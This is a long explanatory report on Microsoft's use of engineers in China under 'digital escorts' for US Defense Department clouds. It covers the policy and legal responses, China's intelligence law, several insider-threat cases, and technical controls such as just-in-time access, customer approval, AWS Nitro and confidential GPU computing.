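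Engineers in China also worked on GCC High, which the Justice Department approved for its own use in early 2020. The department allows only US citizens to maintain its IT systems unless it grants a waiver. Microsoft acknowledges that the security plan it gave the department did not mention foreign engineers, but says it told Justice officials about them before 2020. A Justice employee told ProPublica that officials there learned of the arrangement from the news outlet's reporting. As at the Pentagon, Microsoft may have told someone without the information reaching the people who were later responsible for the system.

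FedRAMP's ability to investigate has since shrunk. The program has about two dozen employees and an annual budget of $10 million, its lowest in a decade. The GSA now says FedRAMP's role is to make sure agencies have enough information to judge the risk themselves, "not to determine if a cloud service is secure enough". Agencies often lack the staff to do this, so they depend on what the provider and its assessor report.

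### A letter, an audit and an investigation

In July 2025, soon after ProPublica published its first report, Microsoft stopped using engineers in China to support Defense Department clouds, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered an immediate review. Senator Tom Cotton, the Republican chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, wrote to Hegseth that existing processes "fail to account for the growing Chinese threat". The review covered tech companies' use of foreign personnel generally. By late August Hegseth's office said it was complete and had identified "a series of possible actions", but the office would not describe them.

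Hegseth announced several measures in a video the following week. The Defense Department's *Pentagon Halts Chinese Coders Affecting DOD Cloud Systems* lists a formal letter of concern to Microsoft, a third-party audit, a separate investigation by the department's experts, and an order to all its software vendors to identify and end any Chinese involvement in its cloud systems.

The letter was a mild sanction. According to ProPublica, it ranks below a "cure notice", which can lead the government to terminate a contract if the company does not fix the problem. The department has not published the letter, but Hegseth said it documented a "breach of trust". In the same video he said Microsoft had designed the program to comply with contracting rules. That may be why he chose a letter, since the department could not easily threaten to terminate a contract over a practice that its own IT agency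 had approved and Microsoft had already partly abandoned.

The audit and the investigation overlap. Hegseth wanted the auditors to review the code and other material that Chinese nationals had submitted. In the investigation, the department's experts were to find out whether the engineers had harmed its systems, including whether "they put anything in the code that we didn't know about". Hegseth did not name the auditor, but he said the audit would cost taxpayers nothing, which suggests that Microsoft is paying. If so, the audit has the same weakness as the annual assessments, unless the department chose the firm and receives the findings directly.

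Both inquiries were likely to be difficult. Companies usually keep source code with a record of who changed it, so an auditor can review it years later. But an auditor can review the commands an escort pasted into a live system only if someone logged or recorded the session, and Microsoft had run such sessions since about 2016.

### From "NEVER" to "non-adversarial countries"

Hegseth's first public position, posted on X in July, was that foreign engineers "from any country" should "NEVER be allowed to maintain or access DoD systems". Applied literally, that would have ended escorted support from India and the European Union as well as China, since Microsoft had engineers in all three working on the department's clouds.

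His own department did not adopt that position. In August, the Office of the Secretary of Defense told ProPublica that using escorted foreign engineers for "infrastructure support" could be "an acceptable risk", depending on factors such as the engineer's country of origin. The office said that in such cases the foreign worker could look at the system but not operate it. A week later, Hegseth declared the use of "Chinese nationals" over, but did not say whether the escort program would continue with engineers from other countries.

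DISA's September 2025 revision of its Security Requirements Guide (SRG) settled that question in favor of escorts. As ProPublica reported, the revised guide allows only "personnel from non-adversarial countries" to work on the department's clouds, which excludes Microsoft's engineers in China but could still allow those in India or Ireland. Two other conditions address complaints about the old program. Escorts must be "technically qualified" in the code, system or technology to which they give access, and providers must keep detailed audit logs showing who the escort and engineer were, their countries of origin, the commands they ran and the settings they changed.

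The rules now allowed remote escorting, which had previously relied on Microsoft's narrow reading of the word "access". Hegseth had called for nearly the opposite in July, although the version the rules allowed was more careful than the one he had condemned.

The logging rule is the more useful of the two conditions. Officials can now see from the log of an escorted session which country the engineer comes from, which no reviewer could have learned from Microsoft's security plan. The log also makes it easier to establish who wrote a harmful command. The rule on escorts' skills is harder to enforce. Someone has to decide how much an escort must know about, say, a storage system before supervising one of the people who built it, and a provider that wants to keep escorts' pay low has a financial interest in a low standard. If the provider's own assessor decides, a training certificate could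 be enough to meet the requirement.

### The ban in the December 2025 defense act

DISA can rewrite its guide whenever it chooses, but Congress made part of the change more durable by writing it into the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the yearly law that sets defense policy. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), the House passed the final version of the fiscal year 2026 act by 312 votes to 112 on December 10, 2025, and the Senate passed it by 77 to 20 a week later. President Trump signed it on December 18.

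The act directs Hegseth to bar people from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea from direct or indirect access to the Defense Department's cloud systems, ProPublica reported. Accounts of the act differ on whether the ban depends on location or citizenship. ProPublica also describes it as covering anyone "based in" those countries, and Nextgov's *Defense authorization bill includes billions for cyber, intelligence matters* (2025) describes a ban on people "physically located in certain nations". GovWin's *Cloud Computing Provisions in the FY 2026 NDAA* (2025), an analysis for government contractors, instead describes a ban on citizens of "foreign countries of concern", whether or not an American supervises them. It identifies the provision as section 1692.

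The confusion probably goes back to the House. Elise Stefanik, a New York Republican, proposed a ban based on citizenship in *Amendment to the Rules Committee Print 119–8* (2025). She gave it a title about people "who are not citizens of the United States or allied countries", but its text barred only citizens of countries of concern. The title would seem to cover an engineer with Brazilian citizenship, but the text does not. The House Republican Cloakroom's *H.R. 3838*, a list of amendments for members, simplified the amendment to a ban on all "non-US citizens". The House adopted it by voice vote along with dozens of others. It became section 1616 of the House bill, and the Senate bill had a similar provision, according to GovWin's *Cloud Computing Provisions in the Draft FY 2026 NDAA*.

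Negotiators then changed the provision. According to GovWin, the final title refers only to "certain individuals" and no longer mentions citizenship. The act also includes a schedule of briefings to Congress that Stefanik's draft lacked. GovWin's summary of the final ban follows the House draft almost phrase for phrase, but Nextgov's phrase "physically located" has no equivalent there and so presumably came from the new text. The ban therefore more likely depends on location than on citizenship, though short summaries are weak evidence of a statute's scope.

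The table below uses the wording of each measure to show how the difference would affect four engineers whom a provider might want to use in escorted sessions.

| Measure | Chinese citizen in Shanghai | Chinese citizen in Dublin | US citizen in Shanghai | Indian citizen in Hyderabad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's withdrawal, July 2025 | Barred | Allowed | Barred | Allowed |
| Hegseth's post on X, July 2025 | Barred | Barred | Allowed | Barred |
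| Hegseth's video, August 2025 | Barred | Barred | Allowed | Allowed |
| Revised SRG, September 2025 | Barred | Unclear | Unclear | Allowed |
| Defense act, as Nextgov describes it | Barred | Allowed | Barred | Allowed |
| Defense act, as GovWin describes it | Barred | Barred | Allowed | Allowed |

A citizenship test would also apply to people inside the United States. Under the nationality rules for Levels 4 and 5, a Chinese citizen with permanent residence who works in Seattle needs no escort. Stefanik's draft would have barred that person. It also made no exception for dual citizens, so on a literal reading an American who also held Iranian citizenship could not have used a Defense Department cloud. GovWin advises contractors to verify the citizenship of everyone working on the department's cloud contracts. Under a location test, contractors would need to know where each person logs in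 from, which personnel files may not show.

### Direct and indirect access

Microsoft had defended its program by saying that its engineers abroad had "no direct access" to customers' data or systems. Stefanik's draft would have ruled out that defense by defining and banning both direct and indirect access.

The draft defined direct access as physical access to a system, software or data, or logical access that let a person change, control, configure or deploy it. Logical access included access through a "proxy". An engineer in China who wrote commands for an escort to paste into the system would probably have had direct access, with the escort as the proxy. The draft also separately barred citizens of the named countries from maintaining a system, supervised or not, so Microsoft would have gained little by arguing that an escort who is free to refuse a command is more than a proxy.

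Indirect access means obtaining information from a system about its technical details, operation or security. Stefanik's examples included system configurations, network architecture, performance metrics and access logs. The category is broad enough to include a support engineer who reads an error log from a Pentagon server, even if Microsoft had removed every name and file from it. It also includes an engineer who only watches a session, a role the department had described in August as potentially acceptable for some foreign staff.

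The definitions fit less well when an engineer in Shanghai writes code for a product that Microsoft sells worldwide and a colleague in Virginia later installs the new version on a Defense Department cloud. The engineer never connects to that cloud or receives information from it. The draft covered access by "programmatic means" that lets a person modify software, and a strict reading might include the engineer's work. A looser reading would cover only people with some ability to act on the department's own copy. Hegseth's August order to end "any Chinese involvement" seems to include such code, and a company with product teams in China would find it far harder to obey that order than to end escort sessions.

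The enacted law also covers direct and indirect access. Stefanik's definitions are a useful guide to what its supporters wanted those words to mean, but the negotiators who rewrote the rest of the section may have changed the definitions too.

The ban applies only to the Defense Department's clouds. Microsoft told ProPublica that it has stopped using engineers in China for government systems in general. The Justice Department has its own rule, but for many civilian agencies the change is a company decision that Microsoft could reverse.

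### The state of the inquiries

When the defense act became law in December 2025, the Pentagon did not respond to ProPublica's request for an update on the audit and the investigation. In March 2026, seven months after Hegseth announced them, ProPublica reported that the department was still investigating and that officials thought the practice could have compromised national security. The department later told ProPublica that it could not comment on whether it had found anything. The lack of an announcement is weak evidence either way. If investigators found that engineers had planted something in the code, the department might keep that secret while it made repairs. It would have less reason to withhold a clean result, but it might also announce nothing if investigators had too few records to reach a conclusion.

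ProPublica reported that the act required the defense secretary to brief the congressional defense committees on the changes by June 1, 2026, and requires annual briefings for three years after that. These must cover security incidents, how well the controls are working and any recommendations for new laws or rules. The briefings can be held behind closed doors, so the public may not learn what they contain.

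The first briefing was due at a useful time for legislators, who write a new defense bill each year. The House bill for fiscal year 2027, *H. R. 8800* (Bill Sponsor, 2026), is dated May 13, 2026. The Senate committee sent its own version, *Senate Bill 4784* (Bill Sponsor, 2026), to the full Senate on June 15, two weeks after the briefing was due.

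## Does it matter where the engineer sits?

Congress barred people in four countries from the Defense Department's clouds because it assumed that the risk depends on who an engineer is and where they are. But Matthew Erickson, a former Microsoft engineer who worked on the escort system, told ProPublica that a colleague's country of origin gave him no reason for extra suspicion and that he saw no additional threat from Microsoft employees based abroad.

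Erickson may well have been right about his colleagues' character, but people who worry about location are mostly worried about governments. An engineer in Shanghai may be as honest as one in Seattle and still have far less freedom to refuse a police request.

### A visit from state security

Harry Coker held senior posts at the CIA and the National Security Agency before he became national cyber director in the Biden administration. He told ProPublica that an operative would see escorted support as a route to "extremely valuable access", and that he and his former colleagues "would love to have had access like that". Given his experience, his opinion is good evidence that the arrangement was attractive to spy agencies, but not that China exploited it. He wondered whether the arrangement might explain some of the trouble the United States has had over the years, but he did not point to a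 particular attack.

Jeremy Daum, a specialist in Chinese law at Yale, described two ways an agency could use such jobs. It could place a trained intelligence officer in one, or it could press the people who already do the work for information. The second is much easier at home than abroad. To get help from an engineer in Seattle, a Chinese agency has to find a suitable person, invent a pretext, offer money and risk being reported to the FBI. In Shanghai, its officers can invite the engineer in for a talk. They may not need to offer anything, because the engineer's job, home and family are within their reach.

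Location also affects whether American courts can punish an engineer. Someone who plants a back door in a government system from Seattle risks years in prison, but an engineer who does it from Shanghai at the request of state security has little to fear from an American court, because the United States and China have no extradition treaty. That engineer may also have a good deal to fear from refusing. American investigators cannot search the engineer's apartment or seize a laptop there without Chinese help. Microsoft could fire the engineer, but that is a weak deterrent compared with what the Chinese state can threaten.

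David Mihelcic, a former chief technology officer of DISA, told ProPublica that the engineer in an escorted session is "probably in the Chinese intelligence service". No published evidence shows that this is likely, but the engineer's location would still matter if Mihelcic were wrong. Chinese intelligence officers who wanted to know how the Pentagon's cloud was configured could question an ordinary engineer who had worked on it that week.

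### What Chinese law asks of an engineer

Warnings about Chinese staff usually cite the National People's Congress' *National Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (2017). Article 7 requires every organization and citizen to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work "in accordance with the law", and to keep what they learn about it secret. Article 14 lets intelligence agencies demand that help. China amended the law in April 2018, and Du and Yu's (2020) summary on the legal site China Justice Observer lists the same power.

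The law also lets intelligence officers with the right papers enter restricted premises, question people and examine files (Article 16). They can requisition communications equipment and buildings, and install their own equipment where they consider it necessary (Article 17). They can also set up cooperative relationships with individuals and entrust work to them (Article 12). Anyone who obstructs intelligence work risks dismissal, up to 15 days' detention or, in serious cases, prosecution (Article 28). The penalties for leaking secrets about intelligence work are similar (Article 29).

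The secrecy duty may be the most awkward part for a cloud provider. An engineer who told Microsoft about a visit from state security could be breaking the law. A company could therefore have honest staff and sound rules on reporting suspicious approaches, and still not learn of such a visit.

The law also requires intelligence agencies to act lawfully, respect human rights and protect the legitimate interests of individuals and organizations (Article 8), and it allows people to report or sue officers who abuse their powers (Article 27). China Daily reported in 2019 that, after some Western media raised concerns about Article 7 and suggested that their countries restrict products from the telecoms company Huawei, the Chinese foreign ministry replied that critics should read Article 7 together with Article 8.

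Scholars disagree about how much Article 7 demands. In a 2024 essay, Daum wrote that it was far from clear that the article was meant to make people actively help gather information. He pointed out that it has no enforcement mechanism of its own, since the penalties are for obstruction. The law does not define "intelligence", but Article 11 requires agencies to collect information about foreign-backed acts that endanger China's security, to prevent, stop or punish them. On that reading, the law is mainly about counterintelligence. Gu Bin, of Beijing Foreign Studies University, likewise argues that intelligence work under the law must be defensive.

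Tanner (2017), in *Beijing's New National Intelligence Law*, reads the law much more broadly. He argues that it moved citizens' duties "from defense to offense", because earlier laws required people to help stop spies and this one requires them to help with the state's own intelligence work. Articles 2 to 4 tie that work to almost any national interest, including economic development. The law does not distinguish obstructing that work from failing to help with it, and it never explicitly allows anyone to refuse.

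The drafting history doesn't settle the matter. A May 2017 draft listed "enterprises" among those who must assist, but the final text refers only to organizations and citizens. Tanner takes this as a softening, though he notes that officers could still approach a company's staff as individuals. In *Kinas underrättelselag* (2025), a Swedish brief on the law, Carlsson takes the deletion as a deliberate choice to cover every kind of organization. She concludes that the law applies to a foreign company's operations in China but not to its parent company abroad. If so, the duty to assist falls on Microsoft's Chinese subsidiary but not on its headquarters near Seattle. NCSC, the US government's counterintelligence center, is more cautious. Its bulletin *Safeguarding Our Future* (2023) tells American companies that the law "may force" their locally employed Chinese nationals to assist intelligence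 efforts.

No court has tested any of these readings in public. Yang (2019), in *Is Huawei compelled by Chinese law to help with espionage?*, asked lawyers about an opinion, commissioned by Huawei, in which the Chinese firm Zhong Lun argued that no law empowers the authorities to demand back doors in Huawei's networks. Wang Congwei, a partner at a Beijing firm, thought Huawei could not refuse a demand for data stored in China. Another Chinese partner, who asked not to be named, said the country had no litigation path for challenging such a demand. Yang found no public example of a company refusing such a request except by leaving China.

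Daum reads Article 7 narrowly, but he doesn't think the officers' power comes from it, and he warns that a Chinese citizen would find it hard to resist a direct request. Carlsson likewise writes that the duty to help confirms an existing practice, and that refusing is difficult because of power and custom more than any statute. Paul Haswell, a lawyer in Hong Kong, told Yang that people who turn the state down will face consequences "regardless of what any law says". A lawyer's narrow reading of Article 7 therefore doesn't assure a provider that its engineers could refuse a request.

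A case from 2005, twelve years before the law, supports them. A Chinese court sentenced the journalist Shi Tao to 10 years in prison after Yahoo, an American company, supplied information about his emails. Shi was Chinese, though, and the case does not show that the authorities would use an American company's staff against a foreign government.

### How far the pressure travels

If the pressure on engineers comes from the Chinese state's power over them, it should be weaker outside China, and it probably is. Chinese officers have no authority in a Dublin office, and an engineer there can go to the Irish police. But the pressure does not disappear. Carlsson says the duty to assist also covers Chinese citizens living abroad, though Huawei's lawyers dispute this. She adds that the authorities can use family or property in China to pressure people abroad, including those who have given up Chinese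 citizenship or never held it.

This makes a citizenship test look better than a location test in one respect, since it would cover the engineer in Dublin. But Carlsson writes that China's leaders give weight to ancestry in deciding who is Chinese, and that people of Chinese origin are therefore more likely to face surveillance and pressure. A provider that excluded everyone Beijing might try to pressure would exclude loyal citizens of other countries because of their ancestry.

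The argument from compulsion is also about particular states, so "offshore" is too broad a word for it. An engineer in Hyderabad or Dublin is offshore to the Pentagon but not within easy reach of Chinese state security. A European government could make a similar argument against engineers in Seattle, because American law can also force companies to hand over data. One difference, which the unnamed partner pointed out to Yang, is that companies can fight such orders in an American court. Microsoft won an appeal against a demand for data stored in Dublin before Congress changed the law.

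### The escort can be bought too

Someone who thinks an engineer's access matters more than their location can accept all of this but reply that it covers only one way of exploiting insider access. Criminals and spies also bribe people, deceive them, take over their computers and get hired under false names. These methods work in any country, and the damage depends on how much access the insider has. Banning access from certain countries does not reduce the access of the remaining insiders.

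The digital escorts, for example, lived in the United States, held clearances and had logins to the Pentagon's cloud, which the engineers in China did not. Some earned $18 an hour. An intelligence agency seeking access to that cloud could have approached an escort instead of an engineer.

Chinese intelligence may already know who many of these people are. Around the time Microsoft was developing the escort program, hackers whom investigators linked to the Chinese state stole personal information on more than 22 million people, most of them applicants for US security clearances, according to ProPublica.

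In June 2026 the Justice Department announced that it had seized 13 websites aimed at people with security clearances. The sites posed as those of consulting companies or similar organizations. From November 2023 the operators advertised vague jobs such as "Senior Analyst" on hiring platforms including Upwork and Wellfound, using stolen identities and AI-generated photographs. They paid relatively large sums for research reports and then pressed the writers for "insider" information. Officials believe the operators worked for Chinese intelligence, but the operators have denied that any foreign government was involved.

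The FBI learned of the sites from some targets who thought the work was odd and reported it. Tucker (2026), in *FBI seizes 13 websites that officials say were used by China*, quotes an FBI official who said people had come forward about unusual payments, such as cryptocurrency. The bureau believes there are more sites like these. The government has not said how many people sold information or what they revealed.

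This case supports both sides. If officials are right, Chinese intelligence was recruiting Americans with privileged access in the United States, which a ban on foreign engineers would not prevent. But the scheme came to light because the targets could safely call the FBI. An engineer in Shanghai who thought a request from state security was odd would have no comparable authority to report it to.

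### Four insiders and where they were

In other cases, people had more direct access to company systems. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase disclosed in May 2025 that criminals had bribed support agents outside the United States, including in India, to copy customer records. The agents could see names, addresses, images of identity documents and account balances, but could not move customers' money. The criminals wanted the records so they could pose as Coinbase and trick customers into sending them cryptocurrency. They also demanded $20 million from the company, which refused to pay.

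In the preceding months, Coinbase's monitoring had caught some of the agents opening records without a business reason, and the company had fired them. It concluded that these incidents were part of a single campaign only after the extortion email arrived. A ban on support from China would have made no difference. The agents' wages may have mattered more than their distance from headquarters, since a bribe that an American engineer would ignore can be worth months of a support agent's pay.

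Linwei Ding, a Chinese citizen, worked for Google in California on the software that runs its AI data centers. Prosecutors said he copied text from confidential files into a notes program on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account, while he was building his own AI company in China. Google began to uncover what he had done in late 2023, after it learned that he had presented himself as the head of a startup at an investor event in Beijing. A San Francisco jury convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in January 2026.

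A location rule would not have stopped Ding, who worked in the United States, but a citizenship rule would have. His case also shows how easily an employee can get around a simple location check. According to prosecutors, a colleague scanned his badge at a Google building while Ding was in China, making it look as if he was at work.

North Korean IT workers use this kind of deception to get remote jobs at American companies. They apply under stolen or borrowed identities, and an accomplice in the United States receives the work laptop and keeps it connected, so that the new employee appears to log in from an American home. One accomplice, Christina Chapman, ran a "laptop farm" from her house in Arizona and was sentenced in July 2025 to eight and a half years in prison for a scheme that placed workers at more than 300 companies. The employers did not know they had hired anyone offshore. A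 contractor that enforces the defense act's ban by checking addresses in personnel files would also miss these workers.

| Case | Access held | Where the person was | How it came to light | Known loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coinbase support agents | Customer records | Outside the US, including India | Monitoring caught some lookups; an extortion email revealed the campaign | Data on about 69,000 people; estimated cost of $180 million to $400 million |
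| Linwei Ding | Google's confidential files on AI data centers | California | Google learned of his appearance in Beijing | More than 1,000 files |
| Chapman's North Korean workers | Remote employees' accounts | Abroad, while appearing to be in the US | A federal investigation, including a search of her house | More than $17 million in illicit revenue |
| Targets of the 13 websites | Knowledge of sensitive government work | Mostly the US, as far as is public | Targets contacted the FBI | Not published |

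In a fifth case, from 2022, the hacking group Lapsus$ took over the computer of a support engineer at a contractor to Okta, whose software manages other companies' logins. Okta concluded that the hackers had controlled the computer for 25 minutes and reached two customers' accounts. Okta had received a security alert in January, but the public learned of the breach in March, when the hackers posted screenshots. The engineer's country and loyalties played no part, because the hackers could use the engineer's access without the engineer's cooperation.

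These cases favor the argument from privilege on prevention. A rule barring only people in China would have prevented none of them, except possibly those involving some North Korean workers who were operating from there. Narrower access would have reduced the loss in most of them. A support agent who can open a customer's record only while that customer is on the line has much less to sell than one who can browse every record.

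Location mattered more after the crimes. Ding went to trial and Chapman to prison because they lived where American police could arrest them. If Ding had worked from Beijing, Google could have dismissed him and asked prosecutors to indict him, but he might never have had to face the charges. The prospect of prison also deters some people, though nobody can count them.

How much an engineer's location matters depends on who would want the customer's data. A cryptocurrency exchange's most likely attackers are criminals offering bribes, so the staff's pay and the breadth of their access are better guides to the risk than their country. The Pentagon is a known target of one particular state, so it makes little sense to give people within that state's reach a regular role in repairing its systems. That justifies the ban, as long as nobody assumes the remaining engineers are safe because they are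 elsewhere.

### The engineers who maintained SharePoint

In July 2025, when the escort program became public, Microsoft announced that hackers working for the Chinese state had exploited flaws in SharePoint, its software for sharing documents within an organization. The hackers broke into the systems of hundreds of companies and government agencies, including the Department of Homeland Security and the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the country's nuclear weapons. Microsoft did not mention that a team in China had maintained SharePoint for years. ProPublica reported this in August, after viewing screenshots of an internal work-tracking system that showed employees in China had recently fixed bugs in the version under attack.

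No public evidence shows that anyone on the team helped the hackers. ProPublica reported that it was unclear whether Microsoft's staff in China had any role. Microsoft said that an engineer in the United States supervised the team, that managers reviewed its code, and that it was already moving the work elsewhere.

The hackers attacked the "on-premises" version of SharePoint, which customers install on their own servers. The team in China did not need a login to those servers, so there was no session for an escort to watch. If its members had wanted to help an attacker, they could have planted a flaw in the code or passed on one that they or their colleagues had found, and neither escorts nor login rules would have prevented this.

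Chinese law could also lead a loyal engineer to help hackers unintentionally. NCSC describes a 2021 rule under which companies operating in China must report software vulnerabilities to the authorities, and may not disclose them publicly or share them abroad until officials have assessed them. The center warns that this may let the authorities exploit a flaw before anyone else knows about it. An engineer who found a bug in SharePoint and followed that rule could have given a hacker the means to exploit it. Nobody has shown that this happened, either in this case or with Microsoft's products generally.

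The attacks could also have ordinary explanations. A researcher unconnected to Microsoft's team had demonstrated an attack on SharePoint at a hacking contest in Berlin in May 2025, so outsiders were able to find such flaws. Microsoft traced the first attacks to July 7. It released a patch the next day, but the hackers found a way around it, which a capable group can often do by studying the patch. The timing of the first attacks, one day before the patch, does look suspicious, but it would look just as suspicious if the leak had come from Seattle or from one of the security firms that sometimes receive details of a flaw in advance.

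The two agencies that commented reported little known damage. A Homeland Security spokesperson said there was no evidence that hackers had taken data from the department. The Energy Department, which includes the nuclear agency, said it was "minimally impacted" and knew of no compromised sensitive or classified information. Elsewhere, attackers used the flaws to spread ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files so that the attackers can demand payment for their release.

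SharePoint is therefore an example of exposure and should not be counted as an insider attack. People in China worked on software that sensitive American agencies relied on, a channel that the debate about escorts had largely missed.

### The cases that nobody finds

The Pentagon has declined to tell ProPublica what its investigation found, but no one has made public a compromise through a digital escort session.

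That would be more reassuring if people had been looking for one during the program's nine years. In 2024 Tom Schiller, a former contractor at the staffing firm Insight Global, complained about escorting to a Defense Department hotline and to several members of Congress. The office of DISA's inspector general interviewed him and three other people connected to the firm, him under oath. It then closed the case after what it called a preliminary analysis and referred the matter to DISA's management, ProPublica reported. Schiller described the escort system accurately, but he also believed that Microsoft was conspiring with the Chinese government, for which ProPublica found no proof, and this probably made people less willing to listen to him.

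Successful espionage also stays secret. The extortionists who bribed Coinbase's agents had to reveal themselves to collect a ransom, and Ding had to present his company to investors. An intelligence agency that learned how the Pentagon's firewalls were set up would tell nobody, and the engineer who had explained them would have good reason to keep quiet too. The known cases therefore overrepresent thieves who wanted money and people who lived where the FBI could investigate. This bias makes location look less important than it may be, because the cases that would best support the argument from compulsion are also the hardest to find.

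Even a complete list of cases would not give the risk per engineer. Suppose investigators found two insider thefts by staff in China and ten by staff in the United States. If 500 people in China and 10,000 in the United States had comparable access, the rate in China would be four times as high. If 5,000 people in China had that access, the rate there would be less than half the American rate. Microsoft publishes the countries from which staff may need access to customer data, but no large provider publishes how many people in each country have such access or how often they use it.

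The Defense Department should now be able to partly answer this question using the session logs that its rules require. Officials could count escorted sessions by the engineer's country of origin and compare how many led to an incident report. This would miss any incidents that no escort or reviewer noticed.

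## Can technical controls make an untrusted engineer safe to use?

A ban on engineers in China doesn't change anyone else's access. Providers can reduce that access with technical controls, which apply to engineers wherever they work and don't depend on guessing who is loyal. Suppose 40 storage servers have stalled, and the engineer who knows how to restart them secretly works for a foreign intelligence service. The engineer hopes to copy customers' data during the repair or create an account that someone else can use later.

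### Permission for one task

Under just-in-time access, an engineer starts with no privileges on the servers. Microsoft uses this approach for its 365 office services and calls it "Zero Standing Access". An engineer who wants to update the service or see customer data must justify the request to an authorized manager. Microsoft's Lockbox system then grants only the rights the task needs, for a limited time. On Azure, Microsoft's software evaluates each request based on the resource the engineer wants to reach, the permissions the job requires and how the engineer signed in. It may also require approval from a support lead or an engineering manager.

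Granting privileges only on request and for a limited time works well against stolen passwords, because most accounts have no privileges most of the time. It also makes browsing harder, which would have helped against Coinbase's bribed support agents. But the engineer with the 40 stalled servers has a genuine reason to request access, and once it is granted, can do anything the privileges allow until they expire. An engineer who can cause faults can also create reasons to request access.

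A manager who approves an engineer's request for access usually doesn't know what commands the engineer will run. A second qualified person who reads each command before it runs gives much better protection. Microsoft's digital escorts were in a position to do this but often lacked the skills.

Dual approval fails if the two people collude or the second stops reading carefully, as can easily happen after hundreds of harmless changes. Two engineers in the same Shanghai office could also come under pressure from the same government officers. The second person is therefore a better safeguard if they work in another country and report to a different manager. The provider also has to pay for two skilled people to be on duty overnight.

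### When the customer has to agree

Some providers let customers refuse requests for access to their data. If a repair on Azure requires direct access to a customer's data, a service called Customer Lockbox notifies the customer and holds the request until the customer responds. Topedia's *New admin role in Microsoft Entra* (2026) reports that 42 Azure services support these requests. For some of them, the customer's approver has needed the most powerful administrator role in the organization, but Microsoft is introducing a narrower role for approving requests. Google Cloud's *Overview of Access Approval* describes a similar service that requires Google's support and engineering teams to get the customer's explicit approval before they access its data.

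Customer approval is a good defense against a support agent who wants to look through files for no reason. It is weaker against a skilled engineer during a real outage, because the customer wants the fault fixed and cannot judge the repair. The customer may also never receive a request, because Microsoft can bypass Lockbox in some emergencies or for legal reasons (Directions on Microsoft, 2026).

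Google's Access Transparency logs, which record its staff's access to customers' content, also have exceptions. Google Cloud's *Access Transparency exclusions* lists access that the law forbids Google to tell customers about, and work that does not target customer data, such as a query for the average size of records in a database that several customers share. Restarting 40 shared storage servers does not target customer data either, so it would probably not require customer approval.

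Encryption can help enforce a refusal to grant access. Google Cloud lets some customers who manage their own encryption keys see and control requests to use those keys. An engineer who gets past the approval process but cannot use the key sees only encrypted data.

### Recordings, menus and signed releases

A provider can route every session through a gateway that records the screen and the commands, and store the recording where the engineer cannot delete it. Like the audit logs of escorted sessions, a recording is mostly useful after the session, and only if it includes the contents of any script the engineer runs.

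Fixed repair commands remove the need for a script. The engineer chooses "restart storage service" from a menu and enters the server names, and a program that other engineers wrote and tested earlier does the rest. The engineer has nowhere to add a line that creates an account. Microsoft's 2015 patent ranks this kind of menu among the safest methods.

A menu of prewritten commands still has weak points. The engineer chooses which servers to restart, so they could restart healthy ones or all of them at once. A carelessly written command may also accept more than a server's name. The menu covers only faults that somebody foresaw, and AWS's engineers, for example, had to improvise during the DynamoDB outage. Most providers keep some form of emergency access for such cases, which gives a malicious engineer an incentive to report that the menu did not work.

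Engineers also have to update the programs behind the menu. In a well-run release process, an automated system builds the program from code that a colleague has reviewed, and signs it with a key that no engineer holds. The servers then reject any program without a valid signature. This stops an engineer from swapping in a different program after the review or installing one privately. However, a signature doesn't show that the code is harmless, because the system will also sign code with a hidden flaw that the reviewer missed.

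### Taking away the login

In 2017, AWS introduced Nitro, the hardware and software underlying its rented servers. An ordinary cloud server runs a large operating system that administrators can log in to. Nitro moves storage and networking to dedicated hardware and leaves only a small program to keep customers' virtual machines apart. AWS says that nobody can log in to a Nitro server, read the memory of a customer's virtual machine or access data on its encrypted disks. For maintenance, staff use a limited set of commands, which AWS logs and audits, and none of these can reach customer data.

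The engineer with the stalled servers would find little to exploit in this system. AWS accepts that a malicious insider could still do some damage. NCC Group, a British security consultancy that reviewed the system, wrote that AWS had chosen a design in which such a person could do about as much harm as a small hardware failure.

AWS hired NCC Group for this work in late 2022. *Public Report* (Redford, 2023) describes an architecture review that focused on specific claims AWS had made about Nitro's security. The consultants examined the design of the maintenance commands and how AWS develops and deploys them. Including development and deployment was sensible, because someone who could quietly add a command could defeat the controls. AWS quotes the consultants' finding that there were no gaps "as a matter of design".

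An architecture review can show that a system would protect customers if AWS built and ran it as described, but not that every server matches the design or that no programmer made a mistake. The review is also more than three years old. AWS has since added "mathematical proof of correctness" for the component that isolates customers' workloads, which is stronger evidence about that component but does not cover everything around it. AWS has also written its limits on operator access into its service terms, so a customer could sue if those limits turned out not to hold.

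The guarantee applies to the servers AWS rents out, not to every service AWS runs on them. The manual repair during the DynamoDB outage shows that somebody at AWS could change that service directly, regardless of the rules for the underlying servers.

### Encrypting data while a GPU uses it

Nitro's customers rely on AWS to restrain its own staff. Confidential computing is meant to remove that reliance. The processor encrypts data while it is in use, so the machine's operator should not be able to read it. The customer then has to trust the chipmaker, but much less of the cloud provider.

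On a server with NVIDIA GPUs, the main Intel or AMD processor places the customer's virtual machine in encrypted memory and never gives the key to the provider's operating system. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) explains how NVIDIA extends this protection to the GPU. The GPU starts only with firmware that NVIDIA has signed. It then agrees on a secret key with the customer's virtual machine, and the two encrypt everything they send each other. When the virtual machine shuts down, the hardware destroys the keys.

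A customer can check what software and firmware a machine is running through attestation, a report signed by the hardware. The chipmaker builds the signing key into the chip, so a provider's engineer should not be able to forge a report. An AI developer could encrypt its model weights and keep the decryption key on a separate system, which would release the key only if the report matched a list of approved software. The developer needs to control that system, because if the provider ran it, the provider's engineers could approve their own software.

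If an engineer changed the approved software, the attestation report would change and the engineer would not get the key. But attestation only identifies the software. If the developer has approved a program with a back door, the hardware will protect the back door along with the rest of the program.

Sources disagree about whether the GPU's own memory is encrypted. Asad and Grunseid (2026) describe it as encrypted in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*. Yin and Wang (2026) say in *The Serialized Bridge* that the hardware blocks outsiders from the memory but does not encrypt its contents, which fits their finding that calculations inside the GPU run at almost full speed. A remote engineer should be unable to read the memory either way, but the difference could matter to someone who can open the machine.

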